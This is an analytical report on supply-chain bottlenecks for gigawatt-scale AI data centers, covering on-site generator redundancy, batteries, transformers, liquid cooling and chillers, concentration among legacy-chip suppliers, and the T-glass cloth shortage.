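A site without a grid connection needs spare generators, because some are always out for repairs or maintenance. If N generators can carry the full load and the builder installs n, the chance that enough are working is

P = Σ C(n, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = N to n

Here a is the share of the time each generator works, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k generators from n. A site with one gigawatt of computers needs at least 1,200 MW in total. The table assumes that a is 95 percent and that the generators fail independently.

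| Size of each generator | Needed for 1,200 MW | Installed for full power in 99% of hours | Extra capacity | Installed for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | 3 | 5 | 67% | 6 |
| 25 MW | 48 | 55 | 15% | 57 |
| 10 MW | 120 | 133 | 11% | 136 |

A site with small generators needs much less spare capacity, because losing one removes little of its power. This offsets part of their higher fuel cost. A site with large turbines needs more spare capacity, so it takes up more of the turbine makers' output than its own demand suggests.

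A builder might still decide against the second large spare. With three 400 MW turbines and no spare, the site would average 95 percent of full power, since it can keep computing at a reduced level when one fails. One spare raises this to 99.5 percent, which is worth about $1.1 billion a year if the site would earn $24 billion at full power. A second adds only about $110 million a year. At $2,500 per kilowatt, each spare costs $1 billion, or $130 million a year at Epoch AI's rate for facilities, so the first easily pays for itself but the second does not quite cover its cost. Newkirk and colleagues similarly find that 99.9 percent availability from solar isn't worth the cost at any location.

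### Batteries

Even a gas-powered site with enough spares needs batteries, because AI training can change the load faster than a turbine can respond. Thousands of GPUs start and pause together, and the power drawn by one eight-GPU server can swing by thousands of watts within milliseconds. Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, warn that these swings can put mechanical stress on generators. An isolated site's generators have to absorb the whole disturbance, which on a large grid would be shared among many power plants.

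Mohammadi and colleagues describe four layers of storage. Capacitors near the chip smooth changes that last milliseconds or less, and batteries or larger capacitors in the rack handle those lasting up to a few seconds. The uninterruptible power supply covers seconds to minutes, and large batteries outside the building cover minutes to hours.

The size of the outdoor battery depends on what it is used for. If a 400 MW turbine fails and a spare takes 15 minutes to start, the batteries have to deliver 100 megawatt-hours. The packs in Newkirk and colleagues' model store 240 megawatt-hours each but deliver only 60 MW, so the site needs seven to replace the turbine's 400 MW. Running 1,000 MW of load through a 14-hour night without sun takes 14,000 megawatt-hours, or about 58 packs, and getting through a cloudy week takes more.

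### What the site still has to order

On-site power replaces the utility's lines, but the site still needs most of the electrical equipment. In Newkirk and colleagues' gas design, the generators produce power at 13,000 to 19,000 volts. Transformers raise it to 34,500 volts to carry it across the campus, and others lower it to 480 volts at the buildings. The site also needs switchgear for each generator and circuit. It doesn't need a large power transformer until it connects to the transmission grid.

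A 25 MW turbine needs a transformer of about 30 MVA. Transformers below 100 MVA generally arrive much sooner than larger ones, so small turbines can shorten the wait for transformers as well as for generators. A 400 MW turbine needs a transformer above 100 MVA, but a builder who orders both today will probably receive the transformer years before the turbine.

Solar with alternating current also needs transformers, along with inverters. The direct-current version avoids conventional transformers but needs high-voltage converters and protective equipment that manufacturers do not yet make at scale. Newkirk and colleagues assume these supply chains are mature, so the first builders to use direct current could face delays that are not included in their model.

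On-site power can remove the grid bottleneck for a single builder, as it did for xAI, but for the industry as a whole it moves much of the wait to turbine factories and permit offices. Portable turbines are quick to install because they are already built, but Newkirk and colleagues expect continued growth to exhaust the supply of rental units. Builders who want gas power after that will have to order new turbines, competing with the utilities that need them to supply everyone else.

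## Cooling equipment and the choice of design

Builders have more freedom with cooling equipment than with transformers. A builder who cannot get a large transformer can pay more, buy smaller units or generate power on site, but the site will still need transformers of some kind. A chiller can take nine months to arrive, but a site with suitable servers and a suitable climate may need few or none.

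### Why dense racks need liquid

The server maker Supermicro sizes its cooling for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks at 227 kilowatts each, more than twenty times the power of an ordinary rack, according to Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. The same equation applies whether air or water carries that heat away:

heat removed = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

A cubic meter of water absorbs about 4,180 kilojoules for each degree Celsius it warms, while a cubic meter of air absorbs only about 1.2. If the coolant warms by 10 degrees, removing the heat from a 227-kilowatt rack takes 5.4 liters of water or 19 cubic meters of air per second. That much air would have to move through the front of a standard cabinet at about 50 kilometers an hour.

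For a whole site with one gigawatt of heat and the same 10-degree rise, the calculation is

1,000,000 kW ÷ (4.18 kJ per kg per °C × 10 °C) ≈ 23,900 kg a second

or about 24 cubic meters of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic pool in under two minutes. The water circulates, so the site does not consume it. Each loop between the chips and the outdoors has to carry the heat in turn, and a loop that warms by 20 degrees needs only half the flow. Ko, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, simulate a data hall in which the coolant in the racks warms by about 20 degrees at full load and the building's water by 5. At one gigawatt, those figures would mean flows of 12 and 48 cubic meters a second.

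Pumping power is flow times pressure, divided by the pump's efficiency. If a loop carrying 24 cubic meters a second needs three bars of pressure and its pumps are 75 percent efficient, they draw 9.6 MW, or about 1 percent of the site's computing load. Many pumps split the flow, so none has to be unusually large.

### The parts in each loop

The smallest loop runs through the cold plates on the chips. Technicians need to remove a server without draining the rack, so the hoses end in quick-disconnect couplings, whose valves close as the two halves separate. *Why Vera Rubin Changes Everything About Cooling*, a personal blog post by Manish AI, counts 450 of these couplings in one Nvidia GB300 rack. A gigawatt site with 5,900 such racks would have about 2.7 million couplings, and a leak in one of every 100,000 would mean about 27 leaks. The post adds that Vera Rubin trays have no internal hoses,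 which removes some of the joints.

The coolant distribution unit keeps this coolant separate from the building's water, as Supermicro's *What Is a Coolant Distribution Unit (CDU)?* explains. Dirt from the building's pipes could block the narrow channels in a cold plate. Large units commonly handle 2 MW each, so a gigawatt site needs 500 of them and some spares.

A dry cooler, a large radiator with fans, is the outdoor alternative to chillers and cooling towers. It can cool water only to a few degrees above the outdoor air temperature, while a cooling tower can go below it, especially in dry weather. A chiller can cool water to almost any temperature the site needs, but it uses far more electricity than a dry cooler's fans. Dry coolers need a lot of space because they must move more than 80,000 cubic meters of air a second to remove a gigawatt of heat if the air warms by 10 degrees.

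### How warm water replaces chillers

*Estimating data center water use* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a dry cooler brings the fluid to within 5 degrees of the outdoor air. By that rule, a 45-degree loop works without a chiller until the air reaches 40 degrees. If the 45-degree limit applies to coolant entering the rack, the building's water must be slightly cooler. In Ko and colleagues' model, the difference across the distribution unit is 2 degrees, which would lower the outdoor limit to 38 degrees.

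Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) tested this in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, using weather data from 57 cities in 19 climate zones. They looked for the coolant temperature at which a site could run without chillers in at least 99.5 percent of hours. Dry coolers meet that standard on 71 percent of the world's land with 40-degree coolant and on 77 percent with 45-degree coolant. To meet it in every climate zone, dry coolers need 49-degree coolant, while cooling towers need only 33-degree coolant.

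The land shares say little about where companies build, since much of the world's land is cold and empty. The study also uses typical years of weather, while a builder has to plan for unusual heat waves. But even a site that needs chillers on the hottest days can buy fewer of them. Suppose the building's water should be 43 degrees, warms by 10 degrees on its way around, and the outdoor air reaches 41. The dry coolers bring the water from 53 to 46 degrees, and chillers remove the rest:

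chiller share of heat = (41 + 5 − 43) ÷ 10 = 30%

With a conventional loop at 20 degrees, the water would come back at 30, colder than the outdoor air that afternoon. The dry coolers couldn't cool it, so the chillers would have to remove all the heat.

A builder whose chillers are late could also open without them and slow the chips on the hottest afternoons. The excluded 0.5 percent of hours is 44 hours a year. Even shutting down completely for that time would cost a one-gigawatt site at most $120 million a year in lost revenue. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, each month of delay costs a site of that size $460 million to $590 million.

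Warm water also eases the shortage of power equipment. Ko and colleagues simulated a chiller and cooling tower for a Tampa data hall with 2.1 MW of computers. Over six summer days, this equipment drew up to 386 kW, compared with at most 17 kW for the dry cooler's fans. Scaled to a gigawatt, the difference is about 170 MW, close to the capacity of one 200 MVA substation transformer. This estimate is high because the simulated chiller supplied water at 12 degrees, colder than AI racks need. A builder who keeps full-size chillers for heat waves also saves no transformer capacity, because the transformers have to carry the load on the hottest day.

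Warmer coolant makes chips run hotter, and hotter chips leak more current, so they draw more power for the same work. Zhang and colleagues find that with cooling towers and current GPUs, total energy use is lowest with coolant at 31 degrees in Hong Kong and 21 degrees in San Francisco, well below what the hardware can tolerate. A builder short of chillers might still choose 45 degrees, since a few percent more electricity costs less than opening late.

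### What Nvidia has said

In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that with water at 45 degrees, "no water chillers are necessary for data centers." The next day, shares in the chiller makers Johnson Controls and Trane Technologies fell 7.5 percent and 5.3 percent, according to Reuters' *Data center cooling-related stocks drop after Nvidia CEO Huang's comments* (2026). Nvidia later qualified the claim in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, which quotes its director of data center cooling, Ali Heydari, as saying that some climates could need chillers for "maybe 1% of the year."

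Huang said that the previous generation, Grace Blackwell, took equally warm water, and Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia* reports that an Nvidia engineer promised "a dry cooler everywhere in the world" in 2024. The more important change in Vera Rubin is that its servers have no fans, so no part of them relies on cool air. In Ko and colleagues' Tampa example, 20 percent of the heat still goes into the room air, and 45-degree water is too warm to cool it, so the site needs a small chiller.

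Fully liquid-cooled racks remove most of that need, though a site may also contain older servers, storage and battery rooms. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, titled its response *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026). Alex Cordovil of the research firm Dell'Oro Group told Fierce Network that operators have preferred to run GPUs cooler for more speed, and that nobody wants a site to fail in a heat wave. In most of the United States, he expects chillers to run only on the hottest days.

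Orders support Cordovil's view. Trane Technologies (2026) reported 20 percent growth in bookings for the third quarter, with new orders 7 percent above sales. Johnson Controls had a record backlog of $23 billion in October, according to Trader-Zeitung's *Johnson Controls* (2026). Both companies also serve offices, hospitals and factories, so these totals include more than data center orders. Bernstein's *Data Center Chillers (1/3)* (2026) estimates the data center chiller market at about $8 billion, including installation, and expects it to grow roughly 20 percent a year if the share of sites using chillers stays the same.

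### When water decides the design

Conventional cooling towers use about 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt a year, according to NVIDIA. At that rate, a gigawatt data center would use roughly 27,000 cubic meters a day, and Zhang and colleagues' median is similar. A town with little water to spare may refuse to supply that much, which pushes the builder toward dry coolers.

Using dry coolers instead of cooling towers does not necessarily raise the electricity bill. Zhang and colleagues find that dry coolers used less energy in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature they modeled, partly because towers need pumps to keep spraying water. A hybrid cooler that sprays water only when the air is above 30 degrees reduces median water use by 98 percent.

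### Refrigerants and special coolants

Chillers, unlike dry coolers, contain refrigerants, and governments are restricting the older ones because they warm the climate when they leak. A 2020 US law cuts the production and import of hydrofluorocarbons in steps, to 15 percent of their former level by 2036. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency also ruled that, from January 2027, the refrigerant in new data center cooling equipment may have at most 700 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. In 2025 the agency proposed relaxing parts of that rule. R-134a, long a standard refrigerant in large chillers, has about 1,430 times the effect of carbon dioxide, but manufacturers already sell chillers with alternatives below 700. The limit therefore affects which chiller a builder orders more than whether one is available.

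The withdrawal of some fluorinated coolants did more damage to two-phase immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a tank of fluid that boils on the chips and condenses above them. 3M, a leading supplier which sold these fluids as Novec, announced in December 2022 that it would stop making them and its other PFAS, or "forever chemicals", by the end of 2025. Operators who had designed around Novec had to find another fluid and check that it would not damage their equipment.

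Most AI sites avoid the problem because they use ordinary coolant. Nvidia's is 75 percent water and 25 percent propylene glycol, which other industries use as antifreeze. In a Dell'Oro announcement carried by Webull, Cordovil says the dominant design for AI clusters is cold plates with coolant that stays liquid. Immersion had other drawbacks, including its cost and the difficulty of fitting tanks into existing halls, so the loss of a supplier was probably not the deciding factor.

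### Lead times and makers

The construction consultancy Linesight tracks how long equipment takes to arrive. The figures below are for the US and Canada in early 2026. They come from Linesight's *Supply chain*, except for the transformer average, which is from The Next Web.

| Equipment | Lead time in weeks |
|---|---|
| Air handlers for computer rooms | About 24 |
| Most other cooling equipment, including chillers and towers | 26 to 40 |
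| Factory-built cooling modules | About 38 |
| Large generators | 100 to 105 |
| Large power transformers | About 128 |

If transformers take 128 weeks to arrive and a chiller takes 40, a builder can order the chiller 88 weeks after the transformers and receive both at the same time. Prices for chillers and towers have risen only 10 to 12 percent since early 2024, which also suggests that cooling equipment is not a major bottleneck. In Europe, air-cooled chillers took about 42 weeks in 2025 and 36 to 40 in 2026, according to the European edition of Linesight's *Supply chain*. The edition for Asia and the Gulf finds no structural bottleneck in cooling there, but a July article from Linesight (2026) lists chillers among items that often take more than a year in Asia. The quarterly figures are better evidence for a typical order, though large or unusual chillers may well take longer.

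Trane, Johnson Controls, Carrier and Daikin are among the main chiller makers. According to the market report *Coolant Distribution Units (CDU)*, Vertiv is the largest maker of coolant distribution units, with 30 percent of 2025 market revenue, and its rivals include Schneider Electric, Eaton and nVent. Parker Hannifin, Stäubli, CPC and Danfoss make couplings. Linesight does not give lead times for distribution units or couplings, so their availability is harder to judge than that of chillers.

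More than 80 percent of the equipment suppliers Linesight surveyed, including electrical firms, are investing in new or larger plants. *DCF Tours* (Vincent, 2026) describes Ecolab's CoolIT factory in Calgary moving from specialized engineering to industrial production. Suppliers are also building beyond their customers' forecasts, according to *Liquid cooling supply chain demands mean building past forecasts* (Stevens, 2026).

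### Which parts have delayed projects

Documented delays from missing cooling equipment are rare. The unfinished chillers at DataOne's New Jersey site may be one example, though they were not necessarily the main cause of its delay. In Business Journal Daily, Dell'Oro attributes project delays to power, permits, local opposition and unsettled computer designs.

Choosing the wrong design has cost more. *Why AI Chips Need Plumbing* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Meta wrote off $1.3 billion of data center work in late 2022 to redesign for the heat of AI chips. Meta had started buildings for one kind of server and then needed another; no supplier had failed to deliver. The freedom to choose a cooling design is therefore most valuable before construction starts.

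Uptime Institute (2026) surveyed 445 owners and operators in the fall of 2025. Those with supply problems most often blamed backup batteries and power distribution. For the next two or three years, however, respondents picked cooling equipment most often as a supply concern, at 30 percent. Chiller lead times have since held steady or shortened slightly. The newer liquid-cooling parts could still run short because every Vera Rubin site needs them, whatever the climate.

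### Why new makers can enter

New firms can start making coolant distribution units much more easily than large transformers. Danfoss says it sells makers of these units heat exchangers, valves, drives, sensors and controllers (which contain legacy chips). Assembling the units doesn't require the special core steel, vacuum ovens or high-voltage test halls that large transformers do. LiquidStack introduced a new line of units in September (Patrizio, 2026, *LiquidStack unveils liquid-cooling platform targeting AI data centers*), and larger firms have entered the market through acquisitions, as Schneider Electric did with Motivair. Dell'Oro found that revenue from direct liquid cooling grew 85 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Some of that growth may come from higher prices, but Rystad expects the world's transformer capacity to grow much more slowly, by only a little over 10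 percent by 2028.

Chillers are harder to make because they need large compressors, though their makers can shift sales from other buildings to data centers. For couplings and coolant, the main obstacle is approval. Castrol's coolant was accepted for Nvidia's systems after a review of its performance, its effect on other materials and Castrol's supply chain, according to DCD's *Castrol ON PG25 cooling fluids validated for NVIDIA AI factory*. A Vera Rubin rack costs about $9.1 million, so few operators would risk a leak to save money on an untested coupling. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, has published a common coupling design so that halves from different makers fit together, which lets a buyer test a second supplier without redesigning the rack.

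## Supplier concentration: legacy chips

Some of the cheapest chips in a data center come from far fewer firms than cooling equipment, which has many makers and is open to new ones. For example, one company supplies most of the world's server management controllers, and a server cannot go into service without one. This chip could be a bottleneck, depending on how quickly buyers could switch to a substitute.

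### Measuring concentration

Supplier concentration is the degree to which a few firms or countries make most of an input. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares, in percent. It is close to zero when a market has many small suppliers and 10,000 when it has only one. Four firms with 25 percent each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one firm has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, the index rises to 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

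The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small chip that lets operators start, monitor and restart a server remotely. The Taiwanese firm ASPEED had 70 percent of the world market in late 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024). That share puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the market between 4,900 and 5,800, with the upper figure assuming that a single rival had the other 30 percent. In March 2026, the trade publication DIGITIMES still described ASPEED as dominating the market.

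The market for power chips, which convert and control electricity, is less concentrated. The German company Infineon (2026) ranks itself first, but its share has been only around a fifth in recent years. If four rivals were as large, the concentration index would be about 2,000. They are smaller, so the actual figure is lower. The narrower market for power chips in AI servers may be more concentrated.

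### Where the chips sit

Legacy chips are in equipment all over the site. The makers below are examples.

| Equipment | Main legacy chips | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage regulators on the server board | Controllers and power transistors | Infineon, Monolithic Power Systems, Renesas |
| Server management | BMCs | ASPEED, Nuvoton |
| Uninterruptible power supplies | High-voltage power transistors | Infineon, Mitsubishi Electric, Fuji Electric |
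| Pumps and fans | Power transistors and microcontrollers that set the motor's speed | Infineon, STMicroelectronics, Texas Instruments |
| Protective relays | Converters that digitize measurements, and small processors | Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, NXP |

A protective relay compares the current entering a transformer with the current leaving it. If the two don't match after allowing for the change in voltage, the transformer has an internal fault and the relay opens the breakers. A utility would not energize a large transformer without one of these relays.

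The server boards use by far the most chips. A power stage, which combines two power transistors with the circuit that switches them, can supply perhaps 50 amperes continuously. A GPU that takes a thousand amperes needs about 20 of them, and a rack of 72 GPUs needs about 1,440. A gigawatt site with 5,900 racks would need 8.5 million.

Nuvoton expects the number of BMCs per rack to rise to 120, DIGITIMES reported in May 2026. At that rate, the 3,557 racks in Foxconn's estimate for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems would need about 430,000 BMCs. At $50 each, which is probably more than most cost, they would cost $21 million, less than 0.05 percent of the $47 billion total.

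Power chips cost more in total but are still a small expense. Infineon expects data center revenue of close to €4 billion, or $4.49 billion, in the year to September 2027, according to Dow Jones' *Chip Maker Infineon Lifts AI Sales Goal on Strong Data-Center Demand* (2026). That worldwide revenue would equal about a sixth of Epoch AI's cost estimate for the servers and networking of a single one-gigawatt site.

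### When concentration matters

If a supplier stops delivering, the buyer can use up stocks, switch to a second source (another supplier whose part the buyer has approved) or redesign the product to do without the part. The resulting delay is roughly

delay = max(0, time to switch or redesign, whichever is shorter − time stocks last)

Suppose only one firm makes a chip used in pumps, so the index is 10,000. If the pump maker has 24 weeks of stock and can redesign the pump around a common chip in 16 weeks, losing the supplier causes no delay. Now suppose four equal firms make voltage regulators, so the index is only 2,500, but a server board fits just one firm's part. If that firm stops supplying, and the server maker has 8 weeks of stock but needs 50 weeks to approve another part, the delay is 42 weeks. It could be longer if the other three firms have no spare capacity.

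Approval takes so long because no two foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) have identical processes. Engineers must adapt the design to the new foundry's transistors, order test wafers and check the results. They typically run samples hot for about 1,000 hours to find early failures, and the server maker then tests the chip on its own boards. New designs take nearly a year to go from final drawings to mass production, according to *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026) by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce. The firm expects the foundry TSMC to spread its planned cuts in older 12-inch capacity over one to three years, partly because customers need time to approve replacements.

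Even if a rival's chip is already in production, the buyer has to adapt the board and the software to use it. Switching from an ASPEED baseboard management controller (BMC) to a Nuvoton one means changing the firmware and repeating the security tests, since anyone who controls the BMC can control the server. Open-source firmware that supports both makers' chips reduces the work.

Inventories are harder for outsiders to judge. Infineon had 165 days of inventory at the end of June 2026 and planned to cut it to about 150. It considers the extra stock useful protection against geopolitical trouble. But the 165-day figure is a company-wide average that includes half-finished wafers, and Infineon is rationing its AI power chips, so it probably has far fewer of those to spare.

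### China's share

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* estimates that China made about 17 percent of the world's legacy chips in 2015, 32 percent in 2023 and 40 percent in 2025. It projects that China will have roughly half of all capacity by the end of the decade. TrendForce attributes nearly 70 percent of the current expansion in older processes on 12-inch wafers to Chinese foundries.

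Growth seems to have exceeded earlier forecasts. In 2023 TrendForce expected China's share of capacity to rise from 29 percent that year to 33 percent in 2027, according to Evertiq's *China to boost its mature process capacity*. The two firms count differently, but their 2023 figures differ by only three percentage points.

The same forecast had Taiwan's share falling from 49 to 42 percent. Taiwan and China together contribute 49² + 29² = 3,242 to an HHI by country in 2023, and 42² + 33² = 2,853 in 2027. Production becomes less concentrated by this measure, but a US buyer who worries about Chinese export bans becomes more exposed, which the HHI misses because it doesn't account for which supplier is likely to cut off sales.

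A country can also have a large share of production but supply few of the chips in American products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* covers a 2024 survey of 97 companies, including makers of technology hardware, cars and medical devices. About two-thirds of their products by revenue contained, or probably contained, at least one chip from a Chinese-owned foundry, but such chips made up 2.8 percent of all the companies' chips by number and 1.3 percent by value. Much of China's output goes into goods for its own market. The percentages also exclude chips from foreign-owned plants in China.

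The bureau separately surveyed 22 chip suppliers. Of the chips that Chinese foundries made for them, 31 percent had no other foundry available and another 41 percent were already being made at a second foundry. The average car in the survey had over 1,700 chips, so about 48 would come from Chinese foundries and perhaps 15 of those would have no alternative. A carmaker needs every one of them to finish the car. Many companies would not anticipate the problem, since 44 percent of those surveyed could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries.

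### The price rises of 2026

Many power chips come from older factories that use 8-inch wafers, while newer factories use 12-inch ones. TSMC and Samsung are closing 8-inch lines, and TrendForce's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* (2026) projected in January that world 8-inch capacity would fall 2.4 percent in 2026. AI servers need more power chips, and the largest foundries are using nearly 90 percent of their 8-inch capacity, up from about 80 percent in 2025.

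In February, Infineon told customers that AI data centers had caused shortages of some products and that it would raise prices, according to TrendForce's *Infineon to Lift Prices Starting April 2026 Amid AI-Driven Power IC Tightness* (2026). Other suppliers followed. The size of Infineon's increase below comes from Liu and Kuo's *Infineon announces price hikes up to 25%*, and the figures for other chipmakers come from TrendForce. The foundry figures come from TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) and, for the Taiwanese foundry PSMC, 财联社's *多家晶圆代工厂，酝酿涨价* (2026).

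| Supplier | Price rise in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Infineon | Up to 25%, from April |
| Texas Instruments | Second rise of the year, from July |
| JieJie Microelectronics, China | 10% to 20% on power transistors, planned |
| Foundries, 8-inch wafers | 5% to 15% on average between the first and second quarters |
| PSMC | 40%, reportedly planned in September |

Waits have grown too. In April, TrendForce's *Extended Component Lead Times Weigh on General Server Growth* (2026) forecast that lead times for power chips in ordinary servers would rise from 21–26 weeks to 35–40. Lead times for BMCs had already risen from 11–16 weeks to 21–26. These waits are still much shorter than the 128 weeks for a large transformer, but companies such as Amazon buy servers only a few months before a data center opens, so the server maker has to order the chips based on forecast demand or keep them in stock.

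The foundry Vanguard expects older processes to stay in short supply through 2027 (Chen 2026, *Vanguard International Semiconductor sees AI demand lift mature-node prices through 2027*). Industry sources generally expect the shortage to last longer than the one after the pandemic (Liu 2026, *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028*). Suppliers benefit when customers believe these forecasts and sign long contracts, but 8-inch capacity is falling, which makes a quick recovery in supply unlikely.

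### Why few companies build new plants

Infineon's new plant in Dresden cost about €5 billion. To repay that over ten years at a 10 percent return, a plant has to earn about €810 million a year above its running costs. If it sells €3 billion of chips a year and costs €2 billion to run, the remaining €1 billion is enough. A 10 percent fall in prices would leave only €700 million. The owner would keep the plant running, because it would still bring in more than it costs to run, but no one would build another at those prices.

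Companies outside China face roughly this risk. Where the surveyed chip suppliers could compare prices, the median price at Chinese foundries was 10 percent lower. Some suppliers could not find a foundry outside China that wanted the work. The SIA (2025), which represents US chipmakers, argues that China's subsidized expansion is outpacing world demand and displacing investment in other countries. Its members would gain from less Chinese competition, but prices support the argument. Chen (2026), in *AI demand lifts UMC, VIS, PSMC revenue*, reports that foundries competed hard on price from 2023 to 2025 and that Taiwanese quotes rose only after Chinese price cutting eased.

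High prices this year have not removed the risk, because a new plant takes years to build. Infineon broke ground in Dresden in 2023 and opened the plant in 2026. Vanguard and NXP began building a plant in Singapore in late 2024 and plan to start production in 2027. Customer approval can take up to a year, so a plant that a company commits to in December 2026 would probably add little supply before 2030. By then the shortage may be over, and Futurum Group's *Infineon's €5 Billion Dresden Fab Reshapes the Global Power Semiconductor Supply Chain* raises the possibility that the Dresden plant will contribute to the next glut.

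Filling existing buildings is faster, and Infineon has empty cleanroom space in Austria and Malaysia as well as Dresden. Several large customers have signed or are negotiating agreements to reserve capacity for years ahead. The agreements are worth high single-digit billions of euros and include some prepayment, so the customers share the risk of a glut. Infineon's data center revenue was on course for about €2.1 billion in fiscal 2026, so its forecast of close to €4 billion implies nearly doubling sales in a year. Some of the increase will come from higher prices.

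### Whether AI builders can outbid everyone else

In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a month of delay costs a one-gigawatt site $460 million to $590 million, or about $130,000 to $165,000 for each of its 3,557 racks. A rack's 120 management controllers would cost $60,000 at $500 each, which is ten times the generous price assumed earlier. A builder would gladly pay that to avoid a month's delay.

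Suppliers are already favoring AI customers. TrendForce cut its 2026 growth forecast for ordinary servers from nearly 20 percent to about 13 percent because parts were going to AI servers, whose shipments it expected to grow 28 percent. In May, Infineon announced it would shift factory capacity from chips for electric cars to chips for AI data centers. Taiwanese foundries are also switching from display and camera chips to power chips, and TrendForce finds that the displaced customers are turning to Chinese foundries, so AI demand is making other industries more dependent on China.

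Higher bids mostly change who gets the existing chips. By July, chip designers worried they would have orders but no supply, and that offering more money would not help, according to DIGITIMES's *成熟製程、後段產能皆吃緊 IC設計業恐「有單沒貨、加價無解」* (2026). In August, Infineon expected idle capacity to cost it about €650 million in the fiscal year ending in September 2026, even though it was rationing AI power chips, which suggests it could not easily convert the unused lines to make them.

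Paying more also doesn't help if a government forbids the sale, as carmakers learned in 2025 when a dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia interrupted their deliveries. The US Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025) calls dependence on Chinese chips an economic security risk, although the new tariff it announces stays at zero until June 2027. The direct risk to AI servers looks modest because the leading makers of their power chips and management controllers are not Chinese.

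The risk is probably greater for equipment whose chips the AI company doesn't buy itself. A firm that makes protective relays or pump drives orders far fewer chips than a server maker, so chip suppliers have little reason to serve it first. The AI company could pay for those chips too, but only if it learns which part is missing. Stockpiling chips is cheap compared with waiting for them. At $50 each, a full set of spare management controllers for a gigawatt site would cost about as much as a day or so of delay.

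## Specialty materials with few suppliers

A server maker can usually approve another source for a legacy chip within about a year. Finding another source is harder for some of the materials in chips, cables and converters, because a single company or country produces nearly all of the world's supply of each. A data center needs so little of these materials that their price hardly matters to its builder. The builder depends instead on whether anyone can make more of them and whether manufacturers can do without them.

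### Where the materials enter the buildout

A shortage of copper or electrical steel delays transformers, which delays whole sites. Helium, bromine, high-purity quartz, special glass cloth and build-up film (an insulating layer in chip packages) all go into making chips, so a shortage of any of them reduces the number of chips that reach data centers some months later. Gallium and germanium mostly go into power converters and optical links, which a site still needs once its AI chips have arrived.

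How soon a shortage stops server deliveries depends on which stage of production uses the material. Suppose wafers spend 14 weeks in the chip factory, and packaging and server assembly take another 8. Chip factories use helium at many steps, so if supplies stop and stocks last 10 weeks, half-finished wafers get stuck and server deliveries stop after 18 weeks (10 + 8). Quartz is used much earlier, in the crucibles where wafer makers melt silicon. If quartz supplies stop and stocks of crucibles and blank wafers last 10 weeks, the factory can still finish every wafer it has started, so deliveries stop after 32 weeks (10 + 14 + 8).

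Builders might not notice a short interruption, because a site waiting for power could receive its chips a few months late and still open on time.

### What the glass cloth does

An AI processor and its memory sit on a substrate, a small rigid board that links their tiny contacts to the wider wiring of the server board. Its core is resin with glass cloth inside. If the substrate expands much more than silicon when heated, the package bends and its connections can crack.

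change in length = expansion coefficient × length × temperature change

In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the layer that connects the processor to its memory covers 1,700 square millimeters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*. A square of that area is about 41 millimeters wide. When the temperature rises by 200 degrees, silicon of that width expands by about 21 micrometers, low-expansion T-glass by about 23, and ordinary E-glass by about 45. The resin and copper in the substrate expand more than any of these, so the glass cloth in the substrate has to limit their expansion.

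The Japanese company Nitto Boseki (Nittobo) makes about 90 percent of the world's T-glass. It melts the ingredients at 1,600 to 1,700 degrees, draws the glass into fiber, twists the fiber into yarn and weaves the yarn into very thin cloth. Tom's Hardware reports that several Taiwanese and Chinese firms have tried to make comparable cloth, but that too little of it has been good enough. E-glass is cheap and plentiful, but manufacturers use it mainly for simpler chips.

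T-glass is a tiny part of the cost of AI. Nittobo expects sales of ¥77.8 billion (about $490 million) in the year to March 2027 from its electronic materials business, which makes other cloth and yarn as well as T-glass, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* (2026). That is about 1 percent of what Foxconn expects a single gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems to cost.

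### The glass cloth shortage in late 2026

The shortage is almost three years old and has not eased. In November, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026) reported that Nittobo would invest another ¥20 billion, about $127 million. Later that month, Evertiq's *PCB, copper & laminate supply update* (2026) still called glass cloth the bottleneck for circuit boards, with prices rising every month. Makers of laminate, the sheets of resin and cloth that go into boards, have moved capacity to the grades AI servers need, so standard board material is becoming scarce too.

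Nittobo's production lines are at capacity, and its new cloth plant in Fukushima will not ship until July 2027. The slowest step in adding capacity is building the yarn furnaces, according to *What Does Nittobo Do?* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter article based on the company's filings. Weaving is easier to expand, and Nittobo expects a competitor, Nan Ya Plastics, to weave about a fifth of its cloth by 2027.

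Nittobo plans to raise its capacity to three times its fiscal 2025 level by the year ending March 2029 and to 3.6 times that level a year later. Its president, Hisanobu Hayashi, says even tripling "will not be enough", and a rough calculation supports him. If AI server shipments kept growing at the 28 percent a year that TrendForce expected for 2026, they would roughly double in three years. The connecting layer in Nvidia's packages doubled in area between Hopper and Blackwell. If the amount of cloth in each package also doubled over the same three years, demand would rise more than fourfold.

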